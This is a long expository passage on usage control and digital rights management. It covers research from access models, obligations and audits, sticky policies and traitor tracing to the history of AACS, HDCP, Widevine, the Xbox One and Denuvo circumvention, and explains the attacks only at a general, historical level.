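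Reverse usage control also reverses the trusted-client problem. Once the log is on the distributor's computer, the distributor is the operator and Alice is the policy setter. She is even less able to enforce her rules than the distributor was, because the distributor at least chose the software that plays the song. Park and Sandhu recognised that one party would probably build and run the whole system, and that the others could not rely on that party to protect them. They concluded that reverse usage control needed either a voluntary commitment from whoever ran the system or a law.

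Health records also involve a third party, the patient, who may be neither the provider nor the consumer of a record but still has an interest in who reads it. Park and Sandhu called such a person an "identifiee". They discussed PCASSO, a system for secure access to medical records over the internet. It let patients see who had read their records but not decide who was allowed to read them. Park and Sandhu thought patients should have the right to consent.

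If the hospital's viewing program reports each time someone at the insurer opens the record, the patient may want to see the report. The insurer's employees may object that the report also tracks their work. A complete model would have to reconcile all these claims, but the core model covers only what the consumer may do with the provider's data. Park and Sandhu left the relations between the parties for later work.

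### A model that assumes a working monitor

Park and Sandhu knew that the client was the weak point. In 2002 they wrote that it was "still not easy" to build a virtual machine that people could trust on a malicious host. They compared the virtual machine to a mobile agent, which has the same problem.

A year later Sandhu and Park rated client-side monitors less trustworthy than server-side ones. They thought the weakest were those on general-purpose computers, which an owner can manipulate relatively easily. Additional hardware such as a smartcard might help. They considered dedicated devices such as e-book readers and DVD players relatively secure because they can do fewer things.

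The history of the DVD supports only part of this ranking. The first break came through a program on a personal computer, which fits the ranking. But Stevenson then showed how to work out other players' keys from a single key, so a dedicated player could lose its secret without anyone opening it. A device's security depends on the whole scheme it belongs to, including the weakest client that shares its keys.

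The ranking also raises a difficulty for usage control. Sandhu and Park concluded that client-side monitors on ordinary computers suited applications that did not need much assurance. A music shop may be one, since it can tolerate losing some copies. Ordinary clients were least adequate for the White House document and the patient's record, the kind of case that had led the researchers to go beyond DRM.

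Some factors made the problem less severe. In their undated paper, Park and Sandhu estimated that business partners and intelligence agencies would usually send a document to between one and a few hundred recipients, compared with millions for a popular song. An organisation that releases documents only to its own staff can also choose the computers they use and install special hardware. Two organisations with a contract, like the hospital and the insurer, have some influence over each other's systems, though less than over their own.

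The core model does not depend on any of these arrangements. Park and Sandhu deliberately kept it separate from its enforcement because they thought mixing the two would make both harder to understand. They left the details of the client-side monitor out of the 2004 paper, but Park's dissertation describes where to put the client's parts and how to connect them. Park repeated the ranking of client-side monitors there, but wrote that how much trust one needs depends largely on each business's requirements.

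This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, because an administrator needs to know exactly what "five views" means before asking a programmer to enforce it, and the same definition can serve a well-protected server and a badly protected laptop. Park and Sandhu showed that one notation could express military clearances, file permissions, prepaid music and a patient's consent to an operation. For stating rules, the model was a clear advance on both the access matrix and the rights languages.

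But mutable attributes make the missing monitor more important. In usage control, the monitor has to change permissions every time somebody uses the data, whereas in an ordinary access matrix only an administrator changes them. Park and Sandhu therefore noted that a system needs a trustworthy way to modify attributes as well as a trustworthy source for them, and named this as one of the main challenges for later research.

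Without it, the hospital's limit of five views can fail. If the insurer's administrator restores an old backup, the credit returns to five, and the monitor correctly applies the formula to the wrong number.

Keeping the credit on the hospital's server would protect the count. But the insurer's software would still have to contact the server before each view and discard the readable record afterwards, and the insurer can alter that software.

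Sandhu regarded the problem as unsolved. In *Towards a Multi-dimensional Characterization of Dissemination Control*, Thomas and Sandhu (2004) described controlling information after it reaches a legitimate recipient as one of the most important and challenging goals in information security. Sandhu later worked on designs that used trusted hardware for this purpose.

Even a perfect monitor would only partly enforce the hospital's deletion rule. It could block access to the record after 30 days, because the core model allows time-based conditions. But a duty to delete the record after use resembles the usage reports that Park and Sandhu classed as global obligations, and in their scheme, failing to meet such an obligation affects only later requests. The hospital could refuse to send the insurer more records, but it would first have to find out that the insurer had kept the old one.

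## From preventing misuse to observing it, 2002 to 2018

A second line of usage control research, which began at ETH Zurich, studied how the hospital might find out that the insurer had kept the record. Its founders accepted that a provider often cannot enforce a rule on the recipient's machine, and asked which violations the provider could at least notice and what it could do about the others.

### Rules a provider can control and rules it can observe

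*On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) splits a data-protection policy into provisions and obligations. A provision concerns the past or present, so the provider's reference monitor can check it before releasing anything. An obligation concerns the future. When the hospital releases a record, it can only obtain the insurer's commitment to delete the record, because it cannot know whether the insurer will. Including obligations restored the duties after use that Park and Sandhu had left out of their core model.

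Hilty and colleagues then sorted obligations by whether they have a deadline and whether the provider can see what happens:

| | The provider can observe it | The provider cannot observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Has a deadline | Pay a fee within 30 days | Delete the data within 30 days |
| Has no end | Request a fresh copy at least every 30 days | Use the data only for statistics; never pass it on |

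In a 2006 article, *Distributed Usage Control*, the same three researchers also distinguished controllable requirements from observable ones. A requirement is controllable if the provider can prevent violations, and observable if the provider can detect them. The hospital can control who downloads the record from its server. It cannot make the insurer pay a bill, but it can see that no money has arrived, so payment is observable but not controllable. Without a trusted client, the hospital can neither prevent nor detect violations of the ban on forwarding.

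Pretschner, Massacci and Hilty (2007), in *Usage Control in Service-Oriented Architectures*, considered customers who give data to an online service provider. They concluded that observing the provider's behaviour is often more appropriate than trying to control it directly, because customers generally have no control over the provider's computers.

Observation needs an exact definition of a violation. In *On Obligations*, a party violates an obligation on the first day when nothing it could still do would fulfil it. If the insurer has to send a message within three days, it violates the obligation only if it has sent nothing by the end of day 3. If a rule has no end, a monitor can detect that the insurer has broken it but can never confirm that the insurer has fulfilled it. In *Monitors for Usage Control*, Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues showed how to build such monitors with runtime verification,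 which checks a program's behaviour against a formal rule while the program runs.

### Replacing a deletion rule with a report and an audit

Hilty and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with an obligation that the provider cannot observe. The provider can reserve the right to collect evidence, for example through an audit. It can require the recipient to deliver evidence, such as the findings of an independent auditor. Or it can release the data only into an environment that restricts its use, which is DRM. They were unsure how well DRM would suit data protection, but thought it could at least prevent careless violations.

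Their worked example has one government agency giving a citizen's data to another, which must delete it within 90 days. The hospital could treat its 30-day rule in much the same way, and ask for a deletion report as well:

1. Before the release, the insurer signs a statement accepting the rule, possible audits and a stated penalty. The hospital can check this signature at once, so it is a provision.
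2. By day 30, the insurer has to delete every copy and send the hospital a signed report.
3. If no report arrives by the end of day 30, the hospital imposes the penalty.
4. Once the deadline has passed, the hospital may also ask an auditor to search for remaining copies. It can do so every time, at random or only when it is suspicious.
5. If the auditor reports a copy, the hospital imposes the penalty.

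In the researchers' notation, F^≤30 means "at some time within 30 days", and the prefix names the party whose actions count. The main change is from

@insurer [ F^≤30 delete(record) ]

to

@insurer [ F^≤30 send(hospital, "record deleted") ]

The hospital can observe the second action because it receives the message. But the two formulas describe different actions, and an insurer can perform either one without the other:

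| What the insurer does | What the hospital receives | What follows without an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes every copy and reports it | A signed report | No penalty |
| Deletes every copy but forgets to report | Nothing | A penalty, despite the deletion |
| Forgets both | Nothing | A penalty |
| Keeps a copy and reports a deletion | A signed report | No penalty |

The signed report proves that somebody with the insurer's signing key stated that every copy was gone, and the hospital's clock shows that the report arrived on time, but neither proves that anybody deleted anything. The report is still useful because preparing it may remind an honest insurer to look for old copies. If the record turns up later, the insurer will also find it hard to blame an oversight after signing that statement.

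A dishonest insurer can keep a copy on a disk that the auditor never sees. It can forward the record on day 2 and truthfully report on day 30 that it has deleted its own copies. If the rule doesn't cover derived data, it can also calculate the patient's risk score from the record, then delete the record and keep the score.

The audit helps only as far as the auditor can find copies. Finding a copy proves a violation, but failing to find one doesn't prove deletion, because the insurer may have hidden it. Hilty and colleagues explicitly assumed that the auditor can determine whether the recipient deleted the data and always answers on time. Under these assumptions, they showed that every violation leads to a penalty if the agency always investigates violations. They acknowledged that the new rules usually only approximate the old one, and that a ban on forwarding would be hard to audit because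 the provider might not be able to audit everyone who could have received the data.

With random audits, the scheme relies on deterrence, which they left outside their paper. A simple calculation gives an idea of the penalty required. Let *q* be the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that the auditor finds a hidden copy, *P* the penalty and *G* what the insurer gains by keeping the record. An insurer that cares only about money will comply if

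*q* × *d* × *P* > *G*

If the hospital audits one release in 20, those audits find half of the hidden copies, and the insurer gains $10,000 from keeping one, the penalty has to exceed $400,000 to deter it. Few insurers would sign a contract with such a penalty for one record, and a court might refuse to enforce it. Losing its licence or the hospital's future business could be a more realistic threat to the insurer.

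A group in the Netherlands relied on audits even more heavily. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (2005), by Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, describes a system in which recipients can pass on data with its usage policies, but nothing actively enforces those policies. An authority may later require a recipient to justify its actions, and a proof checker tests the justification.

### Sticky policies

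The hospital can also make the insurer accept the rules before opening the file. Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner of IBM proposed in 2002 that people's privacy preferences should travel with their data from one company to the next, an idea known as a "sticky policy". According to *Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont, 2011), the IBM researchers suggested no strong method of attaching the policy to the data. A recipient could therefore remove it.

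Casassa Mont, Pearson and a colleague at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol published a cryptographic method in 2003. It relies on a third party, the "trust authority", which releases the key to the data. The version with ordinary public-key encryption works as follows:

1. The hospital writes a policy and encrypts the record with a new key, *K*.
2. It joins *K* to a short digest of the policy, encrypts both with the trust authority's public key and signs the result. It sends this to the insurer along with the policy and the encrypted record.
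3. The insurer cannot open the record yet, so it sends the policy and the encrypted key to the authority.
4. The authority compares the policy with the digest and checks that the insurer meets the conditions. It may ask for a signed promise, consult a blacklist or use remote attestation to check the insurer's software.
5. The authority logs the promise and sends *K* to the insurer, encrypted with the insurer's public key.
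6. The insurer decrypts *K* and opens the record.

If the insurer deletes the 30-day rule before step 3, the policy no longer matches the digest and the authority can refuse to release the key. The 2003 design did this more directly with identifier-based encryption, in which any text can be an encryption key. The hospital encrypts the record using the policy itself as the key, and the authority produces the matching decryption key only when it is satisfied. A decryption key for an altered policy would not open the record.

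IBM's clearance center had released keys on similar terms for works that publishers sold. The Hewlett-Packard design applied the idea to personal data and gave more weight to the log, which the hospital can use as evidence if the insurer later denies what it promised.

The trust authority learns *K*, so it could read the record if it also obtained the encrypted file. Pearson and Casassa Mont suggested dividing the key among several authorities. If any three of five can reconstruct it, two dishonest authorities learn nothing, and the insurer can still open the record when two are offline.

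EnCoRe, a British project to help people give and withdraw consent, developed sticky policies further. People choose their rules from a list that the service provider publishes, because the provider's software could not interpret rules written freely. A registry tracks where their data has gone, so that changes to their consent can be passed on to other organisations. When a recipient lacks compatible software, the sender can remove details or supply only statistics. By 2011 the researchers had built the core mechanisms but had yet to try them with a customer. They expected the extra work and expense for service providers to be justified mainly where trust was important.

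Cryptography stops binding the policy to the record at step 6. Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledged that the recipient then has all the data and can break the policy. They found that existing ways to protect decrypted data either scaled poorly or made unrealistic demands on the recipient's hardware or operating system. A sticky policy can therefore keep the record from an insurer that refuses the deletion rule, but not from one that accepts the rule and then ignores it.

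### The case for accountability

In *Information Accountability* (2008), Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues argued that the emphasis on preventing misuse was a mistake. They criticised what they called the "hide-it-or-lose-it" approach to privacy and copyright, and wanted systems that make the use of information visible, so that people can judge it against the rules and hold the user responsible.

Weitzner and his colleagues gave the example of a mother whose small child has a severe chronic illness. She buys books about it online, searches the web and joins support groups. Later she is turned down for a job and suspects that a background check marked her as likely to have high health costs. They argued that the harm came from the employer's decision rather than from the bookshop or the support group. She may even want other people to know about her interest in the illness, and hiding it would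 cut her off from them.

They took the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as their model. On their account, the Act lets credit bureaus collect and analyse a great deal of data, but restricts what anyone may do with the resulting reports. Consumers can see their data and have errors corrected. Anyone who denies a person a loan or a job because of a report must justify the decision by pointing to the data behind it.

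They proposed extending this approach to other information by having each computer record data uses that might matter later. The computers would also need a common language for rules, and tools to determine whether a recorded use was permitted.

In *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (2011), Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues added cases in which prevention would be a poor choice even if it worked perfectly. A doctor treating another practice's patient in an emergency may need the patient's records immediately. The system could grant access after recording a medical ID and a brief explanation, and auditors could review the logs afterwards. A researcher may have to read an article before knowing whether a planned use of it is fair. These cases are good reasons to prefer accountability for some rules, regardless of how weak trusted clients are.

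But accountability requires evidence of the violation, somebody to hold responsible, and a court or other authority that can act against that person.

*Information Accountability* puts the logs on the computers where people use the data, so the insurer would keep the evidence of its own conduct. This is the trusted-client problem again. The credit reporting law partly avoids it because people know when they are refused a loan. The mother in the example has only a suspicion, and an employer who found her posts through a private web search might leave no record she could demand.

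Feigenbaum and colleagues argued that a violator can be punished without being identified. They defined a party as accountable for a policy if any violation carries some chance of punishment, even if nobody identifies the violator. For example, website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask search engines not to index certain pages. Nothing enforces the request, but the owner can check the site's logs to see which crawlers ignored it and block them. This works on the owner's server with evidence the owner collects. However, the penalty is small, and a blocked crawler may be able to return under another name. The definition is also easy to satisfy, since a one-in-a-million chance of a small fine would count.

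The credit industry shows how much enforcement depends on whether a court can reach the violator. In 2017 intruders stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus. US courts could reach Equifax, and in 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims over its poor security. In 2020 US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, but an American court cannot try them unless they come into US custody.

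Accountability suits the hospital's insurer fairly well, because the insurer is more like Equifax than like the intruders, but a fine cannot make a published diagnosis secret again.

### Marked copies and traitor tracing

A provider that marks each recipient's copy, as with the hospital's separate reference numbers, can trace a leak without relying on the recipient's logs. *Information Accountability* gives the example of Apple, which in 2007 began selling some songs without DRM but with the buyer's name in the file. The name does not prove that the buyer leaked the song, since somebody may have stolen the buyer's laptop.

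In *Tracing Traitors* (1994), Chor, Fiat and Naor had developed a mathematical version of this idea for services such as pay television. Subscribers need keys to decrypt the broadcasts, and a "traitor" is one who gives keys to people who have not paid. If all subscribers had the same key, a pirate decoder would reveal nothing about its source, so the broadcaster gives each subscriber a different set.

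Suppose, for example, that a broadcaster has eight subscribers, numbered 0 to 7. It creates three pairs of keys, one pair for each binary digit of a subscriber's number. Subscriber 5, whose number is 101 in binary, gets key 1 from the first pair, key 0 from the second and key 1 from the third. The broadcaster splits the key to each programme into three parts, all of them necessary, and encrypts each part twice, once with each key in the corresponding pair, so that every subscriber can recover all three parts. If investigators seize a pirate decoder containing keys 1, 0 and 1, they know that subscriber 5 supplied them.

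This fails when two subscribers cooperate. Suppose subscriber 5 (101) and subscriber 6 (110) pool their keys. Both have key 1 from the first pair, and together they have both keys from each of the other two pairs. They can build a decoder with keys 1, 1 and 1, which points to subscriber 7 (111), who is innocent.

Chor and colleagues designed larger schemes that identify at least one traitor as long as no more than *k* traitors cooperate. In one of these schemes, the number of keys each subscriber holds grows with the square of *k*, and the amount of extra data in the broadcast grows with the fourth power of *k*. Doubling *k* therefore requires four times as many keys and 16 times as much extra data.

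Marked keys also don't help if a subscriber records the decrypted film and shares that, in which case the seller has to mark the film itself. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution*, a review of the field, describes a two-layer system. A code gives each customer a sequence of symbols chosen to remain traceable even if customers cooperate, and a watermark hides those symbols in the film.

Customers who compare their copies can find where the copies differ and mix the versions. Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed a code that still identifies one of these customers. According to *Lower bounds for collusion-secure fingerprinting*, by Peikert, Shelat and Smith, the code's length grows roughly with the cube of the number of colluding customers it must handle, so doubling that number makes the code about eight times as long. Gábor Tardos later designed a code whose length grows roughly with the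 square of that number.

A film has room for a long code because it contains many thousands of frames. A patient's record may be only a page or two, with few places where the wording can vary without changing the medical meaning. The hospital might still trace a careless leak by one insurer, but it could not expect to catch two recipients who compared their copies, or one who retyped the diagnosis as a single sentence.

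The mark may also fail as proof, because the hospital created the insurer's copy and the insurer can argue that the hospital leaked it. In 1996, Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter, one of the inventors of sticky policies, proposed a solution for digital goods in which only the buyer ends up with the marked copy, but the seller can still identify the buyer from a leaked copy.

### What enforcement costs when every machine cooperates

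Pretschner and his colleagues also kept working on enforcement, building systems for organisations that can install monitors on all the computers involved. Even then, some rules are hard to enforce because they concern several computers at once. *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control*, by Kelbert and Pretschner, gives the example of a document that at most three employees may ever read. If two have read it and two more open it simultaneously on different computers, each computer needs information from the other to enforce the limit. A central server could keep the count, but every machine would have to report every relevant event to it. Kelbert and Pretschner investigated how to reduce this communication by letting the computers coordinate among themselves.

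Kelbert (2016) developed the approach in a doctoral thesis, *Data Usage Control for Distributed Systems*. The prototype tracks protected data as it moves between computers and sends the rules with it, so a copy on a second machine is subject to the same restrictions as the original. In a 2018 article with the same title, Kelbert and Pretschner reported that tracking the data and passing on the rules reduced throughput to between 21 and 54 per cent of its normal level. Decentralised enforcement was faster than enforcement through a central server in many situations, but not all.

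That may be acceptable for a few sensitive files, but the protection depends on every computer running the monitor unaltered. This dependence is explicit in a framework from the same line of research, *A Trustworthy Usage Control Enforcement Framework* (Neisse, Pretschner and Di Giacomo, 2013). The framework enforces rules in an operating system and in the software that carries messages between a company's applications. Its implementation is based on trusted computing, which uses hardware to check what software a machine is running.

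An employer can meet this condition on its own computers, but the hospital cannot ensure that the insurer does.

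## Revocable keys and protected hardware in DRM, 2005 to 2026

Film studios could not check millions of customers' players. Having learned from the DVD, the studios and their partners assumed that attackers would extract keys from some players for its high-definition successors, Blu-ray and HD DVD, and they planned how to shut those players out. Streaming services and console makers also used hardware that hides keys from its owner.

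### A separate set of keys for every player

A consortium that included Disney, Warner, Sony, Toshiba, Intel, Microsoft and IBM developed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). The consortium published the specification in April 2005, so the system did not depend on keeping its method secret. AACS uses a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, which are too long for the kind of search that had broken CSS.

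The bigger change was in how keys were assigned to players. Under CSS, all players of one model shared a key, so revoking a leaked key would have stopped every player of that model from playing new discs. AACS was designed to give each player its own set of secret keys. A disc player may never connect to a network, so each new disc has to carry the information that excludes compromised players. The disc has no room for a separate entry for each of the millions of players that are still allowed.

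Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech had published a solution in 2001. (Moni Naor had co-invented traitor tracing, and Lotspiech had argued in 1998 that a personal computer could not be a trusted system.) Suppose there are eight players, numbered 1 to 8. The licensing body splits them into halves (1–4 and 5–8), then pairs, then single players. Each of these groups has a secret. Anyone who has a group's secret can calculate the secrets of the two smaller groups inside it, but not the secret of the larger group that contains it. A player receives secrets only for groups it does *not* belong to. Player 1, for example, gets the secrets for 5–8, 3–4 and 2.

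Now suppose somebody publishes the secrets of player 5. On new discs, the licensing body encrypts the "media key", which every player needs, with a key that players can calculate only from the secret for player 5:

| Players | Secret they already hold | How they reach the secret for player 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Group 5–8 | Calculate 5–6, then 5 |
| 7 and 8 | Group 5–6 | Calculate 5 |
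| 6 | Player 5 | They already have it |
| 5 | None of these | Impossible |

The seven remaining players can therefore all use one encrypted copy of the media key. If each player had only its own key, the disc would need seven copies.

The licensing body excludes players in different halves by treating each half as a smaller tree, for which players hold further secrets. Excluding *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 encrypted copies, however many players exist. Each player also needs few secrets. It holds seven in a system of eight players, and would hold 466 in a system of about a billion.

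A player combines the media key with a serial number on the disc that ordinary recorders cannot copy. The result unlocks the title keys, which unlock the film. AACS also includes a form of traitor tracing, in which a studio can supply several versions of a few short scenes and any one player can open only one version of each.

### The key extractions of 2006 and 2007

The first AACS discs went on sale in April 2006. On 26 December, someone using the name "muslix64" published a program that decrypted HD DVDs if the user supplied the right keys. Other people found keys by inspecting the memory of player programs on their own computers. Schneier had described this weakness after the DVD break, and using a better cipher did not remove it.

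In January 2007 a website began to collect title keys, each of which opened one film. On 13 February somebody extracted a "processing key", which opened every AACS disc released up to then. Players calculate this key from their secrets and use it to open the media key. In the example above, it is the key that seven players share. Giving each player different secrets had not prevented this, because the scheme saves space by having many players calculate the same key. Nobody can tell from a shared key which player leaked it.

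On 16 April the licensing body announced that it had revoked the keys of two popular programs, WinDVD and PowerDVD. Their makers supplied updates with new keys, and customers had to install them to watch new films. Revocation worked as its designers intended, since the old keys did not open new discs. But the attackers could start again on the new discs, and they were soon ahead of the studios:

| Version of the key data on the disc | First discs on sale | Break became public | Time |
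|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 5 days before sale |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Same day |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About 198 days |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 days |

These dates come mostly from hobbyists' forums, so somebody may have broken a version privately before the date shown. They suggest that revocation sometimes gave the studios half a year of protection and sometimes none. The company SlySoft also sold a program for copying the discs and updated it as new versions appeared.

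Revocation could not protect discs that customers already owned. The factory presses the key data permanently into each disc, so the keys of 2006 will always open a disc from 2006. Likewise, if the hospital revoked the insurer's viewing program, the insurer could not open new records but could still read old ones.

The licensing body sent legal notices to websites to try to suppress the processing key. Users of the news site Digg kept posting it, and the site's administrators gave up removing it. For the later Ultra HD discs, the licensing body required player programs on personal computers to run inside SGX, a protected region of Intel's processors.

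### HDCP and its master key

AACS protects a film as far as the player. A separate system from Intel, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), encrypts the picture on the cable from the player to the television. Each HDCP device has a public number and 40 secret keys. When two devices connect, they exchange public numbers, and each uses the other's number to select which of its own secret keys to add up. The two totals match because a central authority calculated every device's secret keys from a single master table. If a device's keys leak, the authority can put its public number on a blocklist.

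Since the calculation uses only addition, each secret key gives a simple equation about the master table. In 2001 Scott Crosby and four colleagues showed that someone with the keys of about 40 devices could solve these equations and recover the whole table. The manufacturers kept the design, and in September 2010 somebody published the table, which Intel confirmed was genuine.

Blocklists are useless against someone who has the master table, because that person can calculate working keys for any public number. If the authority blocks one number, the attacker can choose another, including one that belongs to an honest customer's television. Revocation works only if the secrets of a few compromised devices do not reveal those of the rest.

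### Streaming and the two levels of Widevine

A streaming service keeps the keys on its server and releases them on request, as IBM's clearance center did. If the service stops trusting a type of device, it can therefore refuse to supply keys for old films as well as new ones, which a disc manufacturer cannot do. The device must still protect each key it receives.

The most widespread system of this kind is Google's Widevine, which Netflix and Disney+ use. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, put the number of devices with Widevine at more than five billion. Many of those devices have a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor meant to keep code and data secret and unaltered even from the machine's owner. Widevine uses it for its highest security level, L1, and has a software-only level, L3, for devices without one:

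| | L1 | L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the device decrypts and processes the video | Inside the trusted execution environment | In ordinary software |
| What hides the device's root key | Hardware | Obfuscated code |
| Best picture | High definition and above | Below high definition |

L1 devices must also protect the video after decryption. According to *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023), the chain of software that an L1 device verifies at startup must include the parts that carry the video. A service that sends its highest-quality video only to L1 devices limits what it loses when the software level fails.

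L3 has failed several times. Patat and his colleagues wanted the root key of an L3 phone, from which an attacker can derive every later key. They first studied the L1 program, which was easier to read because its makers had not obfuscated it and had left debugging messages in it. They learned from it how the protocol worked, and therefore when the L3 software would have to load its root key. They watched the phone's memory at that point and found the key without having to understand the obfuscated code.

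The researchers reported the flaw, and Google issued a patch. But patching has limited use because all L3 devices receive the same key for a given film, so an attacker can choose the oldest phone that a service still supports. Patat and colleagues therefore concluded that Widevine was "as secure as the weakest one" of its L3 versions. Services have a commercial reason to keep supporting old phones because their owners are paying customers.

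L1 is harder to break but not immune. In 2021 a researcher named Zhao described recovering the root key of a Pixel 4 phone from its trusted execution environment. He did not show how to decrypt films with it, but Patat and his colleagues worked out the remaining steps of the protocol. A leak from one L1 phone does not expose the root keys of other phones, though it may be enough to release a film in high definition.

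Patat and his colleagues also found a mistake unrelated to the client. Netflix encrypted its video but not its soundtracks, which anyone with the right web address could download for about 12 hours, even without an account. Netflix had not realised this. Six other large services encrypted their soundtracks.

Microsoft's PlayReady also has software and hardware levels. In 2024 the Polish researcher Adam Gowdiak showed that he could extract film keys, including keys for Netflix, from the software level on Windows computers. Like the Widevine software, it briefly held the keys in memory with too little protection.

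Researchers have had more legal freedom to publish such work since October 2018, when US officials extended the exemptions for security research. That freedom does not extend to distributing working tools. In November 2020 Google had the code-sharing site GitHub remove a browser extension that contained an extracted Widevine key, and all copies of the extension.

### The Xbox One

The Xbox One is the best evidence that a trusted client can resist attack. Microsoft released the console in November 2013, and in 2019 Tony Chen, one of its security engineers, gave a talk on how his team had protected it. Pure Xbox (2026) recalled the talk when somebody finally broke the console's security.

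Chen's team treated the console's owner as the attacker. They trusted only the main chip and assumed the owner could read or alter everything around it, including the disk, the memory and the wiring. The chip therefore had to encrypt or check whatever it stored outside itself. This is close to the design Kent proposed in 1980, with a single chip in place of his sealed module.

The Xbox One's hardware defences withstood attack for more than 12 years. Early in 2026 Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented what TechSpot called the first public, reproducible breach of them. Attackers had defeated the previous model, the Xbox 360, by interfering with the processor's reset signal, and Microsoft had blocked that method. Gaasedelen instead interrupted the chip's power supply twice, at precise moments. The first interruption made the chip skip a step that protects its memory, and the second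 made it run his code. The flaw is in the first program the chip runs at startup. That program is part of the silicon, so Microsoft cannot correct it on consoles already sold.

Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called this "an impressive feat". In 2000 he had expected secure hardware to delay professional pirates by only a few years, and the console lasted much longer. Unlike DeCSS, the break has not produced a program that ordinary users can run. It works only on the original version of the console and, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, is impractical for widespread use.

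Microsoft had several advantages that most policy setters lack. It chose every component of the console. Customers paid for the protective hardware because they wanted to play games on it, whereas IBM's ABYSS had offered its buyers nothing in return for the expense. Attackers may also have had less reason to break the protection, because from 2016 owners could run their own programs in an official developer mode, and many of the console's games were also available for Windows, where pirates could copy them more easily. The console's record is therefore strong evidence about the hardware but weaker evidence about how well it protected the games.

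By 2026 Microsoft had been selling the next generation of consoles for more than five years, so the break probably cost it very little.

### The argument that delay is enough

A publisher that earns most of its money soon after a release may not need protection that lasts. This is usually true of game publishers that use Denuvo, a program that makes Windows games hard to alter and copy. Denuvo runs on ordinary computers without special hardware.

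Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* traces Denuvo's uneven record. Attackers broke the first version in about a month in 2014. The next version lasted roughly a year and a half, but by 2017 attackers were breaking games on the day of release. Between 2020 and 2025, only two people seem to have been trying to break Denuvo, and most games that used it stayed unbroken.

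William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue a game loses when attackers break its protection by comparing games broken at different times. His study, which appeared online in 2024, covers 86 Denuvo games released on the Steam online shop between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Most publishers do not disclose their sales, so he estimated weekly revenue from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

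The comparison is fair only if the timing of a break is unrelated to how well the game would have sold anyway. Volckmann looked for characteristics that might predict an early break and found none. According to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*, more expensive or better-reviewed games were not cracked sooner.

His estimates of the loss, as given in WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), fall quickly with time. The last column applies them to an imaginary game that would have earned $50 million if nobody had broken it:

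| When attackers break the game | Loss of total revenue | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Week of release | About 20% | $10 million |
| Six weeks later | About 5% | $2.5 million |
| Twelve weeks later | Almost none | Almost nothing |

On these figures, keeping a game uncracked for the first six weeks is worth $7.5 million to the publisher, and keeping it uncracked for another six is worth only $2.5 million. Volckmann concluded that there is "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", meaning for more than three months. Some publishers later remove Denuvo, which pleases customers who blame it for slowing their games.

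News reports disagree on what the average effect of 15 per cent measures. TechSpot describes it as the share of total revenue that Denuvo protected, while heise online describes it as the shortfall of cracked games during their first 12 weeks.

The estimates rely on reviews and player counts, which measure sales only indirectly, although pirates cannot easily distort the reviews because Steam accepts them only from people with the game in their accounts. A more serious limit is that every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study can estimate what a publisher loses when the protection fails, but not how many customers refused to buy a protected game. The study also leaves out the work of adding Denuvo and what publishers pay for it.

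Research on music measured what happened to sales when sellers gave up protection. The four major record companies removed DRM from their catalogues at different times from 2007 onwards. In a 2018 study, Laurina Zhang used these differences to compare album sales before and after the change. Digital sales rose by 10 per cent on average. Albums that had sold poorly gained about 30 per cent, while the best-selling ones gained nothing.

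The two findings are compatible. Record companies had been selling the same songs on unprotected CDs for years, so DRM on downloads could not delay piracy and mainly made the legal copy less useful. Removing it may also have helped listeners discover little-known albums by making songs easier to share. A new Denuvo game, however, usually has no unprotected version until somebody breaks the DRM, and players are most eager to buy it in its first weeks, so delaying piracy is valuable.

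A patient's record meets only the first of these conditions, so protection that lasts 12 weeks, or even 12 years, may not be long enough.

### Denuvo in 2026

The delay Volckmann had measured largely disappeared in the winter of 2025–26. In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated how to run a game on top of a hypervisor, a program that sits beneath Windows and controls everything Windows can see. The hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's checks of the computer and supplies the expected answers. One of the people releasing these bypasses argued that Denuvo, which runs as an ordinary program, could never reliably detect something underneath the operating system. Attackers had a bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release.

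Using the bypass is much less convenient than playing a normal pirated game, because users have to switch off many of Windows's security features and give a stranger's program complete control of their computers. This may put off enough people to keep the publisher's loss below 20 per cent, but Volckmann's data end in 2022, so they cannot be used to check. TechSpot reported that Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, was working on a countermeasure.

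In September 2026 Denuvo also sued "voices38", an unidentified person who removes its protection from the games themselves, so that players don't need a hypervisor. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and asks the court to forbid cracks of future games too. Tagliaferri's *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* reports that DenuvOwO, one of the main groups distributing hypervisor bypasses, closed the same month.

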